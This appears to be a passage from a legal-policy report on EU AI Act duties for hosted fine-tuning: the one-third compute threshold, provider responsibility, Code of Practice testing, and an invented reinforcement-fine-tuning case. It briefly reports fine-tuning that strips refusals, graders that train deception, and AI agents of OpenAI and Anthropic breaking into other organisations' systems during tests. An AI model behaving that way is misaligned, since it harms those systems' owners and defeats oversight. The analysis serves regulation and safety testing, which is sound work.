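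The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission does not specify whether a customer's successive modifications are counted together, and advises customers to keep a running total. This will rarely matter in ordinary hosted fine-tuning, but it could matter more for Amazon's Nova Forge, whose customers can add their own data at much earlier stages of training.

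A modifier that does become a provider has limited duties. It must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the heavier duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

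### When the original provider runs the training

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) emphasises that the one-third criterion applies only to downstream actors. In a hosted service, however, the original provider may do the training itself on a customer's instructions, and it is then unclear whether the customer counts as a modifier.

The answer depends partly on what the Commission calls a model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pre-training run. Any later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider" belongs to the same model, even after its release. When the phone company orders a fine-tuning job, OpenAI itself performs the training and keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through an online interface as an example. On this reading, the phone company's model is a version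 of GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's duties as provider extend to it however much computation the customer buys.

The purpose of the lifecycle rule gives this reading less support. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that developers often make small changes to their models after release, and that nobody has found a good boundary between one version and the next. To provide legal certainty, it therefore treats all versions that a provider makes from one pre-training run as the same model. That reasoning fits OpenAI's own updates better than hundreds of thousands of versions that customers ordered for their own purposes.

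The customer could also be seen as the modifier, since it chooses the examples, the grader and the purpose. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it, and the Commission accepts that the company doing the training may not be in charge of the development. The Commission would decide such cases individually, taking contracts into account. But even if the phone company counts as the modifier, its fine-tuning job is far below the one-third threshold, so it would not normally become the provider.

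This could leave nobody responsible for the changes. If the customer made the modification, the fine-tuned version may fall outside the original provider's lifecycle, yet the customer has done too little to become a provider. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If the Act covered only original providers, neither the organisation nor the original provider would have to evaluate the resulting chatbot. Hacker and Holweg find that result unconvincing and argue that some modifiers must become providers.

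Orrick says neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who is responsible when a modification falls below the threshold. It reads them as implying that the original provider is responsible, even if someone else made the change. It sees a likely exception if the customer markets the modified model under the customer's own name. Hacker and Holweg would also treat such branding as a way to become a provider.

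When the original provider runs the service itself, the fine-tuned version is probably best read as still part of the original model. This reading follows the Commission's wording most closely and gives the duties to a company that can test the version and withdraw it. But the footnote says only that control of the weights "may be" important, so customers and providers cannot treat the question as settled.

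Legal responsibility is less clear when a company other than the model's developer hosts the fine-tuning service. Microsoft runs the training on OpenAI's models, but it did not develop them and does not choose the customer's data. Whether it acts on OpenAI's behalf may depend on a contract that is not public. The same uncertainty arises when Amazon fine-tunes Claude.

The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick therefore recommends that providers require this disclosure in their contracts, along with audit rights, limits on permitted modifications and compensation for fines that the customer causes. Anthropic needs such terms more than a provider that runs its own service, because its customers' training data stays on Amazon's cloud.

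The lifecycle question also affects deadlines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This extension covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and would also cover a fine-tuned version if it counts as the same model. A modifier that creates a new model gets no extension, according to the law firm DLA Piper. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days after the cut-off, so GPT-5's deadline may depend on whether it came from a new pre-training run.

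### Whether computation measures the right thing

The main objection to the one-third criterion is that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's risks. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as evidence that it is "technically incorrect" to assume that a small dataset makes only an insubstantial change. DLA Piper reports seeing modest fine-tuning quickly change open models' capabilities with far less than a third of the original computation.

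The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Its underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and the law firm CMS's guide, *General-purpose AI models*, describes the one-third compute threshold as a rule of thumb. DLA Piper therefore thinks a modifier could become a provider well below the threshold. But in separate answers about the guidelines, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A customer below the threshold has good reason to expect that the Commission won't treat it as a provider, though a court could later disagree.

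One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, but it may not be able to. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique that could limit in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning changes behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

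A provider can still foresee that customers will remove a model's refusals, and it can test a realistic worst case. The Commission's reasoning is therefore a better argument for making the original provider responsible for small modifications than for considering those modifications harmless.

The best argument for a rule based on computation is legal certainty, because a customer with the necessary figures can check its legal position before it starts a job. A rule based on changes in behaviour would require testing afterwards and a decision about how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues found no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest comparing the two models' capabilities or individual answers directly, or using a proxy that is easier to measure, such as computation. The proxy would first have to predict the changes that direct tests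 find.

A high threshold is also more proportionate. It would make little sense to require a phone company that spent two dollars on fine-tuning to carry out a frontier developer's risk assessment. The Commission made the threshold relative for a similar reason. Training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model, so a single fixed limit would be stricter for those who modify large models.

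Hacker and Holweg propose a compromise in which a modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if a structured review of likely consequences found major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, but fine-tuning on data full of hate speech would not. The review would catch some small but dangerous jobs, but it would often miss accidental damage, and a malicious customer could lie. For hosted services, explicitly requiring the original provider or host to test fine-tuned versions would probably achieve more than lowering the threshold for customers.

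### What changed in 2026

The one-third criterion appears not to have changed in 2026. In April, the European Commission repeated it, along with both fallback figures, in its answers to common questions, and in May its website still listed the July 2025 guidelines. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), published at the end of July, gives two conflicting 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold and mentions no change to the rule on modifiers.

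The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, began to apply on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems, and Mayer Brown's summary includes no new rule on who counts as the provider of a fine-tuned model.

Enforcement changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An unclear division of responsibility between a provider and a host could therefore now lead to an expensive dispute.

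### When a customer has duties for an AI system

A customer that builds a fine-tuned model into a product can be the provider of an AI system without being the provider of the model. The resulting duties are light for most products. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This duty applies to systems placed on the market after 2 August 2026. Since 2 December 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have also had to mark the output in a form that machines can detect, with some exceptions.

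The duties are much heavier for high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and law enforcement. Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and allow human oversight. Before putting a system on the market, they must also complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products.

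Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, not on how much computation went into the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system through an online interface to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not changed the model. The phone company's system would probably not be high-risk if it only summarised support calls. It probably would be if the company used the summaries to evaluate its call-centre staff, because the Commission's draft guidance interprets the management of workers broadly.

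Experts disagree about whether casual use of a general assistant can make a company the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think it does as soon as the personnel department uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. CERRE considers the answer less clear when staff use an assistant to summarise or compare applications but rank the candidates themselves. It warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems.

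Someone who fine-tunes a high-risk AI system becomes its provider if the fine-tuning substantially modifies the system. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not anticipate it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. There is no one-third threshold, so a small fine-tuning job could qualify. CERRE's harder cases include retraining a recruitment system on the latest year's applications, which may slightly change how it performs for different demographic groups. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

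Responsibility under the AI Act is separate from liability for damage. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. They add that a company may be liable under that directive or general tort law even if it does not count as a provider under the AI Act. A customer could therefore have to pay for harm that its fine-tuned version causes.

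## What EU rules require the original provider to test

The EU requires providers of the most capable models to test them for large-scale risks. No rule explicitly requires these tests to cover what customers could produce by fine-tuning. But the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, fairly clearly implies this duty for providers that sell fine-tuning. They still have a lot of freedom to decide how much testing is enough, and many smaller tunable models probably fall outside the duty.

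### Article 55 and the models it covers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and to assess and reduce systemic risks. These include risks from a model's use as well as its development and sale. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has to consider that customers may remove the model's refusals, even if the law treats the customer as the one who modified it.

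A model can count as having systemic risk in two ways, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model. By the standard estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D, a model with 100 billion active parameters reaches that figure after training on

D = 10²⁵ / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens,

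or about 17 trillion. A model a tenth of that size would need ten times as much text.

Sellers of closed models rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders have to guess. Article 55 very probably covers GPT-5 and probably covers GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Small models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Nova 2 Lite may well be below the threshold. It is harder to tell whether Google's Flash models are.

Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties could therefore apply to the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that customers fine-tuned through Microsoft for only about two months, and by then Microsoft will have stopped training new versions.

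### Fine-tuning in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafting led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) explains how to comply with Article 55. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The signatory describes the results in a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office.

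The chapter mentions fine-tuning several times, but mostly as an example. The table separates what signatories must do from what the chapter only lists.

| Subject | Required | Listed as an example or possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Match the abilities of relevant misusers and the model's expected use | Fine-tuning, as one technique |
| Safeguards | Make them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Fine-tuning attacks, as one kind of pressure |
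| Tests of safeguards | Test as thoroughly as the decision to accept the risk depends on them | Fine-tuning attacks again |
| Sources of risk | Analyse the relevant characteristics of each risk | "Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", and how the provider releases the model |
| Model Report | Update it if the case for accepting the risk is "materially undermined" | "Further post-training", and changes in how people use the model |

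The rule on elicitation matters most. Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario. A provider that keeps a model closed to fine-tuning can argue that outsiders have only prompts and tools. Once it sells fine-tuning, malicious customers can fine-tune the model too, and the provider can hardly match them unless it does the same when it tests.

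Signatories' safeguards must be robust under adversarial pressure, because that requirement follows the word "including", which the chapter's glossary defines as introducing the minimum that signatories must do. Fine-tuning attacks follow "e.g.", so a provider could test other kinds of pressure instead, but it would struggle to justify leaving out an attack that its own service makes possible.

Under the glossary, one model can also have many versions, including "versions fine-tuned for different purposes". In general, a risk assessment covers the versions that together create the systemic risk, such as the most advanced ones, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. A provider doesn't have to assess every customer's model separately and can instead test a few versions that represent the most dangerous ones customers could make.

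### An invented case: adding reinforcement fine-tuning

Suppose the provider in the earlier worked example has signed the chapter and sold ordinary access to its model for six months. Without refusals, the model solved 38% of the biology tasks, and a more dangerous tier in the provider's framework starts at 50%. In its Model Report, the provider accepted the risk partly because the model scored below that tier and partly because ordinary users rarely get past the refusals. The provider now wants to sell reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) on the same model.

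The provider has to update its report because customers could now remove the refusals the report relied on. It might not have to if the report had shown that even a version with specialist training stayed far below 50%, since the provider could then reasonably conclude that RFT did not undermine its argument.

The deadline is less certain. If a "deliberate change to a model" triggers the update, the provider must finish the new assessment before it makes the change available. For other triggers it has a "reasonable amount of time". The provider might argue that it is changing its service, not the model, since the original weights stay the same. The wording doesn't explicitly rule out that argument, but it looks weak because the glossary treats fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model and the chapter calls for interpretation in light of its purpose.

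#### Reassessing and testing

The provider need not repeat any part of the old assessment that still applies, but it does need new risk scenarios. In one, a customer with scientific training writes a grader that rewards the model for helping with a biological weapon. In another, an honest customer writes a faulty grader that trains the model to deceive people. The second scenario is relevant because every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of a model, as well as the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks and from harmful manipulation. The chapter requires tests of a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so testing only its knowledge of weapons would not be enough.

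The provider would then train its own dangerous versions through the planned service and run them against its safeguards. In the earlier example, the specialist version scored 47%, with an interval reaching 54%. The chapter requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", but it doesn't set the size of the margin. A cautious provider would treat 47% as reaching the tier, but another might not. If the provider relies on data screening and runtime filters to make the risk acceptable, it has to test them more thoroughly than before.

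Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the provider searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find qualified evaluators, it may continue without them but must allow for the added uncertainty. A search of that length followed by 20 business days of testing would take about eight weeks.

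Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter doesn't specifically require the provider to let them fine-tune it. Evaluators given only the helpful-only model would see the 38% score but could miss the 47% one, so a careful provider would also give them the fine-tuning service.

If the provider concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it can't open the service as planned. It could limit RFT to approved customers, narrow the permitted range or strengthen its filters, and would then have to assess the risk again.

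#### Reporting and monitoring

The updated Model Report would have to include:

- the versions on the market, and how their risks and safeguards differ
- how the provider brought out the model's abilities, with all relevant results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited
- the limits of each safeguard
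- the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail, such as a higher data limit or repeated fine-tuning
- a log of changes since the last version.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the service opens, so customers could start fine-tuning before any regulator had read the assessment. The provider must share the update within five business days of confirming it. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 business days for the full one.

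After launch, the provider has to monitor the model and tell customers about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. If it learns that the model was involved in a serious incident, it normally has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. If the model is among the provider's most capable, the provider must also update its report on the model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

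The duties belong to the model's provider, so it would need to do the same assessment if another company hosted the service. But the chapter only describes cooperation with licensees and modifiers as important, so the provider would need a contract to get the host's test results. It is unclear whether OpenAI updated a Model Report when Microsoft opened GPT-5 to reinforcement fine-tuning. Signatories give their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

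### What the provider must tell businesses

*Article 53* applies to general-purpose models with or without systemic risk, so it also covers small tunable models. Providers must give businesses that plan to build a model into an AI system "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of that model, but they can protect trade secrets. They must also document their testing and evaluation results, which the authorities can request.

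The Code's Transparency chapter provides a standard form for meeting these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form includes the licence, technical specifications, intended uses, training method, data and energy use. A signatory must normally give businesses the documentation they need within 14 days of a request and keep it for at least ten years.

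None of those categories specifically covers how fine-tuning affects refusals, so a provider could fill in the form without mentioning the problem. But the duty to explain a model's limitations is broader than the form, and the loss of refusals is a limitation that matters to anyone building a product on a tuned model. The better reading is that a provider that knows about this loss should warn customers, though one that gave no warning might still be able to defend itself.

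The provider could give customers a useful warning without revealing any attack method by reporting how often the model answered harmful requests before and after training on ordinary data, and which filters stay on. Article 53 gives customers no right to see the Model Report, where the most relevant tests would be.

### Signatories and enforcement

All the companies behind the main hosted services have signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by late July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but does not prove that it does. A company that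 does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines. Refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

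Rules on how the Commission conducts these evaluations took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that they cover technical access to models and the selection of independent experts. In principle, these experts could test a fine-tuning service by submitting jobs as a customer would.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked AI developers in August about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of released models. The last two are relevant to fine-tuning, but the report doesn't mention customers' fine-tuned versions.

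The best-known inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, but that argument wouldn't help a provider that already sells fine-tuning. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was still asking both companies for more information.

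The Digital Omnibus doesn't appear to have changed Article 53. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that it added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. A customer who fine-tuned a model to produce such material could therefore break the Act without becoming the model's provider. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due in mid-2027.

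### Too much or too little

Some in the industry think the Code requires too much paperwork. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that reporting every six months would divert safety researchers into "producing redundant documentation". It also objected to giving outside evaluators such broad access. The submission seems to concern a draft of the Code. The final text still requires reports every six months for the most capable models, but exempts those that haven't changed since the last report.

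A more serious objection for fine-tuning is that providers may be unable to meet the standard. No known training method reliably stops a determined customer from removing a model's refusals, so a strict reading of "sufficiently robust" could lead providers to close their services, and customers might then move to open models. But the chapter allows a provider to rely on other safeguards, or to argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, even if its refusals don't survive fine-tuning. The provider also has to assess each base model rather than each customer's version, so the work doesn't grow with every fine-tuning job.

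Under the chapter, a provider can skip outside evaluators and the public summary if a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that already qualifies as a safe reference. The comparison must include differences in safeguards and in what the model's setting allows, so a model open to fine-tuning may fail it even against an otherwise identical model that is closed to fine-tuning.

Other critics argue that the AI Office depends too much on what companies tell it. The Future Society and other groups urged the EU, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including their evaluation results. The Office's AI safety team had 38 people in July, according to Soares. A team that size could rerun a few worst-case tests, but it couldn't examine every tunable model and training method.

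The rules also leave out much of the harm that fine-tuning can cause. Article 55 covers only large-scale risks from the most capable models, so it doesn't require anyone to test whether a small tuned model will help with fraud, write insecure code or give dangerous medical advice. Even for covered models, a provider could justify doing little by noting that the Code mentions fine-tuning only as an example.

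For hosted fine-tuning, the case that the duties are too narrow is stronger, because a responsible provider would already do most of what the chapter requires. The 2027 review could close two of the gaps with little extra work. The Code could require providers to include fine-tuning when they test any covered model that customers can tune, and the documentation form could include a line on how fine-tuning affects the model's safety.
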